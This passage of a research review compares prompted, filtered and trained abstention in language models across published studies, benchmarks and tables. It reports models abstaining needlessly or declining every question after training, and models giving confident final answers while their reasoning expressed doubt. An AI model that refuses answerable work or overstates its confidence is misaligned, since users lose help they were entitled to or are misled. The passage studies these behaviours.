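Some larger models do abstain more as the stated confidence threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues found this in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which they tested on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Stating the 0.5 threshold also raised the models' scores when each wrong answer lost 1 point, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro.

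The response was too small. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored below zero, the score for declining every question. The scores, which Moon reprints, ranged from −0.05 to −0.31 at 0.75 and from −1.01 to −1.50 at 0.9. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 means it got at least a sixth of all the questions wrong, despite the instruction to answer only when more than 90% sure.

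Adding a check after the answer raised every model's score at every stated penalty. The model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

Extreme instructions work much better than moderate ones. Without a scoring rule, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, got 16% right and 21% wrong. When told never to abstain, it declined 1.5%, got 22% right and 77% wrong. Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, so its abstentions had been well chosen. The older o4-mini got 20% right under the same instruction, so the two models know about the same amount of this material, and GPT-5-mini's much lower error rate when it can abstain comes from declining to answer.

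In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) varied the threshold in finer steps. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B four-option versions of SimpleQA questions and told them to reply "5", the option to consult an all-knowing model, whenever their confidence was below a threshold between 0% and 100%. The researchers had already measured each model's confidence without offering the option to abstain, using token probabilities calibrated on other questions.

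For GPT-4o they found that the threshold at which it abstains half the time is roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. An obedient model would have a multiplier of 1 and nothing subtracted. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%, and by the same formula the threshold is about 64% at 90% confidence and 10% at 60% confidence. It was too cautious overall, and the change from answering to abstaining was gradual. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

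Under the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. To get enough abstention to study, Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A developer therefore can't assume that the first wording will work.

In contrast, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models barely responded to stated penalties for errors. The paper tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on school maths, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and an error lost up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, but the models still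 answered nearly everything, and their scores on the two harder sets fell far below zero. Telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

Overconfidence explains part of this. Gemini 3 Flash gave an average confidence of 89% on Humanity's Last Exam. If that confidence were accurate, answering would be the right choice at a penalty of 5 but not at 100. Overconfidence explains less of GPT-5-nano's behavior, because its average confidence was 51%.

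### Penalties and rewards for abstaining

Rewarding abstention seems to affect models more than penalizing errors does. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told the model the score for each outcome and asked for its answer and its confidence. Whenever the model abstained, they made it guess, which showed whether the withheld answer would have been right. The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The break-even confidence is (*g* + *b*)/(*a* + *b*), where a right answer earns *a* points, a wrong one loses *b* and abstaining earns *g*.

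| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Break-even confidence | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% | 42% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99% | 47% | 91% | 43% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1% | 40% | 94% | 45% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% | 29% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold had no effect on GPT-5 mini, while raising the reward for abstaining a hundredfold had a large one. Abstaining was then worth 40 points, more than even an answer certain to be right, so the model should have declined every question. It still gave 68% of the right answers it had. GPT-5 mini responds to a higher reward for abstaining, but it does not work out the expected score.

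This could reconcile some of the results. Wang and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues did not reward abstaining and found no response, while Kalai and colleagues rewarded it and found some. But Moon used the same wording as Kalai and colleagues and found no response in small models, and Kalai and colleagues mention a small trial in which stated penalties worked about as well as rewards. Moon suggests that whether abstaining is rewarded matters more than the size of the reward. The 40-point result shows that the size can matter too, at least when it is extremely large.

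Model size is the other obvious possible explanation. In three model families, the larger model did better on Moon's test with a supplied probability, and the frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds while Moon's small models did not. But size can't explain everything. Adding the extra line changed abstention by less than one point in Moon's two 32-billion-parameter models, and models from the same DeepSeek-V3 family responded to Kumaran and colleagues' thresholds but not to Wang and colleagues' penalties.

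The DeepSeek comparison suggests that stating the threshold explicitly may also matter, though the questions differed too. Kumaran and colleagues gave the model the threshold and a specific reply for abstaining, while Wang and colleagues gave a penalty and left the model to work out that 100 points implies a 99% threshold. The paragraph that made Opus 4.8 reject every impossible disk in Yang and Wang's test also stated the confidence level. A capable model given an explicit threshold is probably the most likely to adjust its caution, but none of these studies varied model size, payoffs and wording together.

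### Moving a filter's threshold

A filter applies its threshold by construction. Moon applied one to the same models' answers, using P(True) rescaled on graded answers. The share of questions answered was 46% at *t* = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The table compares the filter's results with the models' own decisions under the rule plus the extra line. The last three columns give the points gained per 100 questions over declining everything, when a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns *t*.

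| Threshold | Line: answered | Line: right | Filter: answered | Filter: right | Line: gain | Filter: gain | Perfect choice: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% | 2.5 | 9.2 | 23.7 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 11.9 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% | −0.5 | 0.1 | 4.7 |

The filter clearly outperforms prompting at 0.5, where the prompted models declined many questions worth answering. At 0.75 the difference is within the margin of error, and at 0.9 neither method gains much. Even at 0.5, the filter earns less than two-fifths of what it would with a perfect choice of questions.

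These results depend on having graded answers to the same kind of questions. When Moon fitted the rescaling on TriviaQA and used the filter on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the filter let through answers to 29% of the questions and lost 6.6 points per 100 questions compared with declining everything, which implies that only about half of those answers were right. The models' own decisions with the extra line gained 0.5 points on the same questions. With the rescaling fitted on PopQA and the filter used on TriviaQA, the filter was too cautious but still gained 14.2 points at a threshold of 0.5. The rescaling had put the cutoff in the wrong place, so a developer who changes subject has to grade new answers and refit it.

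Fitting a filter takes a fair number of graded answers. For the released OLMo 3 at 0.75, a filter fitted on 100 did worse than declining everything, and one fitted on 200 did better. Thresholding the raw P(True) scores, which requires no grades, did far worse than declining everything.

Changing the threshold on a model's stated confidence takes fewer resources, but it doesn't correct the model's overconfidence. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold for each penalty to the stated confidence of ten models, all ten scored much better on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano went from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten still scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

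Zong and colleagues compared such a threshold with a prompt that combines payoffs, a request for confidence and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, with each model answering the same share of questions under both methods, selective risk was 36% with the prompt and 32% with the threshold for GPT-5 mini, 32% and 33% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 52% and 57% for Llama 3 8B. They report that their prompt improved the choice of which answers to withhold by 28.7% on average over the strongest competing method. That average depends heavily on a 78% gain for Llama, and the prompt was 8% worse for GPT-5 mini. For the two newer models, the prompt and the threshold perform about equally well, and the threshold is easier to adjust.

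### Training a model to follow the number

Cheng and colleagues trained a model to adjust its caution to a confidence level in its prompt. This worked, but they tested only levels that were in the training data. A developer would want a model trained on a few levels to behave sensibly at others too, and their test doesn't show whether it would.

Moon tried this with the released OLMo 3 7B and 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Each question appeared in training with no rule, with an instruction never to abstain, and with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The target was the model's own answer if its rescaled P(True) exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. At 0.9, the target was an answer for only 3.3% of the questions. A later version used thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares the share of 1,000 test questions that each version answered with the share answered when a filter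 was applied to the model before this training.

| Threshold in the prompt | Trained on 0.5 and 0.9 | Trained on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The version trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, which it had not seen in training. Since 0.3 is less strict, a model following the rule would have answered more questions there. The model seems to have learned how to behave at 0.5 and 0.9, where it learned to abstain almost always, but not how to extend this sensibly to other thresholds.

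Training on four thresholds largely fixed the order. The share of questions answered fell steadily as the threshold rose, including at 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8, which were absent from training, and only 0.1% of questions failed the reversal check, compared with 14.6% before. The new version also scored better than declining everything at 0.4 and 0.6, though not at 0.75. It failed a test that Moon had set in advance, which required its decisions at each new threshold to match the filter's decisions at that threshold better than the filter's decisions at the neighboring trained thresholds. This test is hard to pass when the thresholds are so close together, and failing it matters less than the steady fall in the share answered. The improvement comes from a single training run with 50% more examples, so the extra examples may have contributed as much as the extra thresholds.

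Both versions had learned to follow the rule in only one wording. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, the share of questions answered at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 1% to between 93% and 94% for the version trained on two thresholds, and to 93% for the other. The untrained model answered 97% with the same line, so one harmless sentence had undone nearly all the training. The first version also failed to follow the same rule when it was stated as a penalty. It answered 32% to 42% of questions when told that errors would lose 1, 3 or 4 points, and it answered no fewer as the penalty rose.

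Qwen2.5 7B did better with the same method. After training on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it scored 8.8 points per 100 questions at 0.75, a threshold not used in training. Before training it scored −5.4. At 0.75, an error loses 3 points and an abstention earns nothing, so declining every question would score 0. One likely reason for the better result is that Qwen knew more of the answers. Even at 0.9, 29% of its training questions had an answer as the target, so training at that threshold probably didn't just teach it to refuse everything. This was again a single run, on 500 questions.

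Moon also tried training the model's stated confidence instead of its decision to answer or abstain, and letting a filter apply the threshold. This mostly failed on OLMo 3, where the model gave nearly every answer the same confidence, 29%, in two of three runs. On Qwen2.5 the stated confidence varied, and the filter gained 7.4 points at 0.75, close to the 8.8 gained by training the decision.

Reinforcement learning has not clearly solved the problem either. Terven and colleagues found no reliable advantage for a reward that followed the stated threshold over a fixed one. According to Moon, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with the threshold in the prompt, but the models' decisions stayed insensitive to it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on varying penalties, and it responded only weakly to them. Their separate models, each trained for one penalty, beat a filter when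 the penalty was high. A developer with one or two fixed, high-stakes uses may therefore do better with a separate model for each than with a filter, but would have to train and maintain each model.

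## New subjects, tasks and formats

Abstention that works on one set of questions can fail on another for three reasons. The confidence score may stop ranking right answers above wrong ones, which lowers the AUROC. The ranking may hold but the threshold may no longer fit, as when Moon's filter, fitted on TriviaQA, let through too many wrong answers on PopQA. Or the model may abstain only when the prompt resembles those in its training data. In Moon's test, simply asking for short replies made a trained model answer almost everything.

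Suppose a filter withholds answers that score below 0.6. On trivia, two right answers score 0.8 and 0.7 and two wrong ones score 0.4 and 0.3, so the filter releases only the right ones. On legal questions, the right answers score 0.5 and 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.2 and 0.1. The filter withholds all four, but the right answers still rank above the wrong ones, so lowering the threshold to 0.3 fixes the problem. If the right answers had scored 0.4 and 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.5 and 0.1, the AUROC would be 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would then release one right answer and one wrong one, no better than withholding at random.

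A misplaced threshold is the easiest failure to repair, because the developer only has to refit it. If the score ranks answers badly, the developer needs a different score, and if the method depends on wording, it needs more varied training. Prompting involves no further training, but a prompt can still work well on one task and badly on another. The fairest test of a trained method therefore compares it with a prompt on the same new questions.

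### Eleven methods on four tasks

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an early and unusually wide comparison of methods, tested eleven existing ones on four tasks: exam questions (MMLU), puzzles that require linking several facts (Knowledge Crosswords), everyday common sense (HellaSwag), and naming the propaganda tactic in a news article. The models tested, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old.

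They measured abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one.

| Family | Methods | Average abstain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Thresholds on token probabilities or stated confidence | 59.5% |
| Training | A probe, a separate verifier model, fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels | 57.6% |
| Consistency | Agreement among several answers, a "none of the above" option | 55.3% |
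| Prompting | Asking the model whether its answer is true, whether it needs more information, or whether its own answer is among the options | 47.5% |

Tossing a coin to decide whether to answer would score 50% on average, however accurate the model is. The prompts scored slightly below 50%, and the best family of methods scored less than 10 points above it. The families also don't match the distinction between prompted and trained abstention. Two of the three "training" methods are confidence filters, and a "none of the above" option is a kind of prompt.

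Fine-tuning on labels worked well when the training and test questions came from the same task. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 answered about 62% of the MMLU questions and got 16% of those wrong. When a prompt asked GPT-3.5 whether its own answer was true, it answered about 67% and got 25% of those wrong. On Knowledge Crosswords, however, fine-tuning made the model decline every question. The task was so hard that most training examples were labeled "I don't know."

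When Feng and colleagues trained on one dataset or model and tested on another, fine-tuning lost 33.8% of its abstain accuracy in the worst case. Abstain accuracy can't show whether the ranking or the threshold failed. Later results suggest that gains on trivia transfer poorly. Cheng and colleagues found little clear benefit on Natural Questions, and every method that Terven and colleagues tried on NQ-Open scored below a model that always abstains.

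Feng and colleagues proposed two methods that need no graded questions. In Cooperate, other models, or the same model prompted to act as different experts, comment on an answer, and a final model decides whether to accept it. In Compete, the model reads a passage that supports a different answer and abstains if such passages change its answer in most attempts.

These methods had the lowest selective risk in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task, but they were not compared with the others at equal coverage. On MMLU, 5% of the answers GPT-3.5 released with Compete were wrong, but it released answers to 34% of the questions. Per 100 questions, Compete withheld about 38 right answers and 28 wrong ones. A threshold on token probabilities was much less cautious and made better decisions overall, with an abstain accuracy of 72% compared with 60% for Compete.

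Feng and colleagues also reworded their prompts for Mistral 7B. Three new versions of the Compete prompt reduced abstain accuracy from 64% to between 58% and 62%. The researchers call the methods relatively robust, which seems fair, but all six rewordings of the two methods scored below the originals. That could happen if they chose the original wording partly because it did well on the test.

### A fixed direction against a trained judgment

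A newer study, *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), compared prompting with trained methods on the same task while varying the dataset. It used four sets of questions with accompanying passages: SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue. Half the questions in each test had no answer in the passage. The model had to judge whether the passage contained enough information, which a system can use to decide whether to abstain.

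One method prompted the unchanged Qwen2.5-7B for this judgment. A second fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 2,000 labeled questions. A third trained a small network that edits the model's hidden states while the model processes the input. Luo, He and colleagues call this network a probe, but unlike the probes described earlier, it changes the model's computation.

Their preferred method calculates a fixed direction in the hidden states instead of training anything:

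*d* = (mean hidden state when the passage is sufficient) − (mean hidden state when it is not).

The score for a new question is *s* = *d*·*h*, where *d* is the direction and *h* is the question's hidden state, and the system abstains if *s* is too low. This confidence filter needs labeled examples but no iterative fitting.

The table gives the share of correct judgments, averaged over the four datasets.

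| Method | Tested on the dataset used for fitting | Tested on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained editing network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 91.2% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning was the best method on familiar data but did worse than the prompt on average on new data. The LoRA model trained on RepLiQA got 99.7% right there but only 69.4% on SQuAD 2.0, where the prompt got 85.6%. Models trained on other datasets did worse than the prompt where it already worked well, but better where it was close to guessing. On the two MuSiQue sets, the prompt got 58.9% and 53.5% right, while LoRA models trained on other datasets averaged 71.0% and 57.5%.

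The comparison also favors the direction, because Luo, He and colleagues reset its threshold for each new dataset but did not reset the trained models' thresholds. Some of the trained models' loss may therefore come from misplaced thresholds. The direction's threshold was reset to the median score, which works because exactly half the questions are unanswerable. A developer who doesn't know what share of users' questions are unanswerable couldn't do this.

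The direction's ranking can also fail, especially in small models. A direction fitted on αNLI, where the model chooses the more likely explanation for two observations, had an AUROC of 0.465 on RepLiQA in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which is worse than chance. The AUROC was 0.795 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Across 20 pairs of different datasets, the average AUROC was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.88 for the larger one.

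### Which part of trained abstention failed

In another experiment, Luo, He and colleagues trained the editing network on MuSiQue questions to choose among two answers and "cannot answer". They then tested it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the more plausible continuation of a short text. Three of the four versions of each HellaSwag item kept enough of the text to answer, and the fourth replaced it with unrelated text.

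Three-way accuracy was the share of items on which the model chose the right continuation or, for the fourth version, "cannot answer". A model that always abstained would score 25%. The trained model scored 68.2%, and the unchanged model scored 70.2% when its prompt offered the same three choices. The difference is 10 of the 500 items, too few to show that the prompt works better than the training.

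To separate the effect of the threshold from how well each system ranked items by answerability, one study reset the threshold on each system's probability of "cannot answer" so that the system declined a quarter of the items, the true share of unanswerable ones.

| Test set | Trained, own decisions | Trained, new threshold | Prompt, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (used in training) | 87.2% | 86.4% | 79.0% |
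| HellaSwag | 68.2% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| αNLI | 73.3% | 81.0% | 81.5% |

The trained score's ranking mostly held up, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.97. The main fault was the original threshold, which suited MuSiQue but was too strict elsewhere and led the trained model to decline 27% of the answerable HellaSwag items. The new threshold recovered about 6 points on HellaSwag and 8 on αNLI.

That still leaves the trained model 4 points behind the prompt on HellaSwag. Worse answers probably explain much of the gap. A similar network, trained on the same data but only to answer questions, lowered accuracy on answerable HellaSwag items from 82.0% to 71.9%. This loss is separate from abstention, so changing the abstention threshold can't recover it.

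Training on two datasets instead of one, with the same total number of examples, cut needless abstention on HellaSwag from 27% to 10%. The model then scored 74.4% without a new threshold. The more varied training data had therefore corrected the threshold, but the model still scored below the recalibrated prompt.

Smaller models had more serious problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on αNLI declined only 8% of the unanswerable HellaSwag items, while the one trained on MuSiQue declined 70% of the answerable ones. Luo, He and colleagues also warn that replacing text leaves traces that a model could detect without judging whether the evidence is sufficient. The high AUROC on these artificial items may not carry over to real users' questions.

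### Six reasons not to answer

*AbstentionBench* tests a wider change, in the reason for abstaining. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and sorts them into six scenarios: questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, concern facts that may have changed since the model's training, have an unclear intent, or leave out necessary context. In an example of missing context, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

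The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A language model grades the replies, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The 2024 and 2025 models had close to perfect recall on one set of unknowable questions but close to zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed, so recall on one kind of question was a poor predictor of recall on another.

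The researchers also compared models before and after particular kinds of training. The table gives averages across the datasets.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (the same model trained to reason) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B (the same model trained to reason) | 81% | 46% |
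| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 42% | 44% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 74% | 53% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 50% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 70% | 57% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 79% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 79% | 66% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy by a few points in both models but cut recall by 28 points in one and 20 in the other. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, while its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The reasoning text often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer, as in Yang and Wang's engineering problems. One explanation the researchers offer is that rewards for correct answers teach models to give a definite answer every time.

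Reasoning does not necessarily damage abstention. OpenAI's o1, which also reasons before it answers, had a recall of 66%, similar to the ordinary models. Some much newer models separated Yang and Wang's solvable and impossible problems perfectly. The loss of abstention in s1.1 and the DeepSeek model is better explained by how their developers trained them.

The lower part of the table covers Tülu 3, a project that published its models after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning made the 8-billion-parameter model far more accurate without improving its abstention, and DPO then improved both. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, lowered recall by 1 or 2 points. The researchers stress this decline, but it is far smaller than the losses in the two reasoning models.

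Performance on questions with missing context also fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, which the averages don't show. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. Tülu 3 may have improved on other questions partly because its training data included part of CoCoNot, which also supplies some of the test questions.

Training for better answers can remove abstention more abruptly. Luo, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models only on questions whose passages contained the answer. The models' answers improved, but the models largely stopped declining unanswerable questions by themselves, so the system had to rely on the fixed direction to decide when to abstain.

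*AbstentionBench* also tested a system prompt that describes when a model should not answer. The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing needless abstention. This shows that models can apply a fitting description, but because the prompt's descriptions match the kinds of question in the test, it does not show that the prompt would help with kinds it does not describe.

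The researchers did not compare this prompt with a version of the same model trained to abstain. The advantage of training seems to depend heavily on how good the competing prompt is, since it was large over Zeng and colleagues' general instruction and small over Liang and colleagues' five worked examples.

### Tracing abstention to training examples

If fine-tuning can raise or lower abstention, it should be possible to find the examples responsible. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for them among 64,000 fine-tuning examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, using four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

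They first chose 300 questions that call for abstention, mostly ones with no known answer or a false premise. Let *f* be the average log-probability that the model gives to a suitable abstaining reply. The influence of a training example *z* is

influence(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the training loss on that example and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The term −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) estimates how the model's weights would move if training gave *z* slightly more weight. Multiplying by ∇*f* turns this movement into an estimated change in abstention.

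Some of the high-scoring examples make intuitive sense. One pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. A low-scoring example pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison.

Luo, Wang and colleagues then changed the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking, 2.5% of the data, and retrained the models. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Replacing the replies in these examples with abstentions had a much larger effect. The table shows recall on *AbstentionBench* questions.

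| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | High-scoring examples rewritten | Low-scoring examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

A small, well-chosen fraction of the data can therefore change how often a model abstains, but much of the change is a general shift toward abstaining. For OLMo2-7B with low-scoring examples rewritten, recall rose by 16 points, but the share of questions on which the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining stayed at 70%. The reported figures imply about 7 more justified abstentions per 100 questions and about 7 more needless ones. Random extra abstention would have added about two needless ones for every justified one, so the model did better than chance at choosing which questions to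 decline. The change is worthwhile only if a false answer to an unanswerable question does more harm than failing to answer an answerable one.

The effect also depended on the kind of question. Rewriting the selected examples greatly improved recall on questions with unknown answers and false premises, which had guided the selection. On questions with missing context, it often did worse than rewriting random examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that the method is precise, but it also means that teaching a model to decline one kind of unanswerable question did not reliably teach it to decline another. They did not test whether an instruction would have carried over better.

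The influence scores transferred fairly well between models. Examples selected with OLMo2-1B remained more effective than random ones in the three larger models, although the size of the effect varied. A developer could therefore use a small model to choose examples for a large one, which takes much less computation.

### Questions whose answers change

Time-dependent questions are hard to label because the right response depends on when the model's training data ended. Feng and colleagues wrote 200 test questions about elections held in 2023 and expected models trained on earlier data to decline them all. Compete declined the most on average across these questions and a set of ambiguous ones. But it also withheld two thirds of GPT-3.5's answers on MMLU, so its high rate may reflect a general tendency to abstain more than an ability to recognize questions about events after the training data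 ended. Mistral 7B abstained less often on elections in Africa and Asia, so users asking about those regions were more likely to get an invented result.

*AbstentionBench* uses FreshQA, a question set whose maintainers keep the reference answers up to date. It compares the October and December 2024 versions and labels a question as calling for abstention if its answer changed between them. A model with older training data can recognize that a fact is likely to change, but it can't know whether the fact changed between those two versions. It may therefore be penalized for sensibly abstaining on a question whose answer stayed the same.

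More accurate models tended to abstain less on FreshQA. Tülu 3's training made the 8-billion-parameter model decline more time-dependent questions that it should have answered. These results suggest that neither general ability nor ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model when its knowledge ends. *AbstentionBench* does not compare its system prompt with abstention training on these questions.

All these tests end with an answer or an abstention. None involves an agent that must decide whether to act, such as by sending a payment, when it lacks information. They therefore provide no direct evidence on whether prompted or trained abstention carries over from answering questions to acting.

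## What the gap says about a model's knowledge of itself

Training often gives better abstention than a prompt, at least on questions like those used in training. This doesn't show that the model already knew which of its answers were doubtful and only had to learn to decline those questions. Training might instead teach it which questions are hard for language models in general, such as those about minor officials or exact dates, and it could learn that without knowing anything about itself. Or training might only make the model decline more often, without improving its choice of what to decline.

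Each explanation makes a prediction that researchers can test.

| What training might do | What should then happen |
|---|---|
| Bring out existing self-knowledge | A score read from the untrained model picks out wrong answers as well as the trained model does |
| Teach general difficulty | Labels based on another model's answers work about as well as labels based on the model's own |
| Only add caution | The advantage disappears when both models answer the same share of questions |

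### Predictions that overlap

In some tests, training only made models more cautious, such as in Wei and colleagues' test of R-Tuning on Llama without documents and Zhu and colleagues' test of plain labels on Natural Questions. But caution can't explain the results of Cheng and colleagues' preference-trained model, which gave both more right answers and more justified abstentions than the prompted model.

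Results on short factual questions fit well with the view that models have self-knowledge before abstention training. Zhang and colleagues found that abstention-trained models and a semantic-entropy filter on the untrained models distinguished right from wrong answers almost equally well. Training therefore added little to this ability. Because semantic entropy needs no graded answers, the information must already have been present in the untrained models' answers.

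This result doesn't show what kind of information it was, because the other two explanations predict the result too. Semantic entropy may largely measure general difficulty, since any model would give varied answers to an obscure question. If training only added caution, the trained model would choose which questions to answer about as well as a filter set to the same coverage. The two systems could also have equal averages while declining different questions.

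The test with borrowed labels is also inconclusive. Cheng and colleagues' Llama model answered far fewer questions when trained on Baichuan's labels than on its own, and its answers were hardly more reliable. If Baichuan's labels had taught the model equally well which questions are hard, the questions it still answered should have been mostly easy, with fewer errors. This result counts somewhat against the difficulty explanation, but the borrowed data also contained more "I don't know" replies.

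Even a clear success with borrowed labels would have been hard to interpret. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Most of one model's labels are therefore correct for another model too, and could help bring out that model's own self-knowledge. The two explanations predict clearly different results only on the remaining 20% of questions.

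### Training a model to predict what it knows

The idea that a model could report its own knowledge goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. Unlike P(True), the model estimates P(IK) before it proposes an answer.

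"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained models to score how likely they were to answer a question correctly. It sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". It then fine-tuned the whole model, with a small extra output that produced the score. On new trivia questions, the largest model's scores were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

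To see whether this ability carried over, they trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python code. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
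| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained on trivia ranked questions better than chance on every task, but much less well outside trivia and arithmetic. The arithmetic result is probably less impressive than it looks, since the size of the numbers indicates how hard a sum is. Calibration transferred worse than ranking. On story completion, the scores were low for nearly every question, so a threshold set on trivia would have withheld almost every answer.

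The model's score also responded to information added to the prompt, although training had included only bare questions. The model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, the score rose to 78%. Partial solutions to maths problems also raised the score, misleading ones raised it less, and hints meant for other problems lowered it. A classifier that had only memorized which topics are hard would not behave this way. The score reflects whether the model can answer with the information it has been given, though another model reading the same article might well give a similar score.

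Kadavath and colleagues therefore tried to separate self-knowledge from difficulty. They took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data, and compared their P(IK) scores on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. If the scores measured only general difficulty, each model should have scored the two sets about equally. The gap is real but too small for a developer to rely on when deciding which of the two models should answer a question.

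Another possible explanation for this result is that each model learned from its own labels which topics it tends to get right. So they also trained each model to predict the other's knowledge. For predicting what A knew, starting from A's weights or B's gave the same AUROC of 0.863. For predicting what B knew, starting from B gave 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. They call the results "mixed but encouraging", which seems fair because only B was better at predicting its own knowledge.

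Asking a model for P(IK) works less well than training it to predict P(IK). In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon asked 12 small open models whether they knew each answer and used the replies to choose which questions to decline. This withheld about 6 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than the models' own decisions did. The margin of error just includes zero, and Moon treats such comparisons as fragile, but there is no sign that asking drew out knowledge the models had failed to use.

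### The familiar-name circuit

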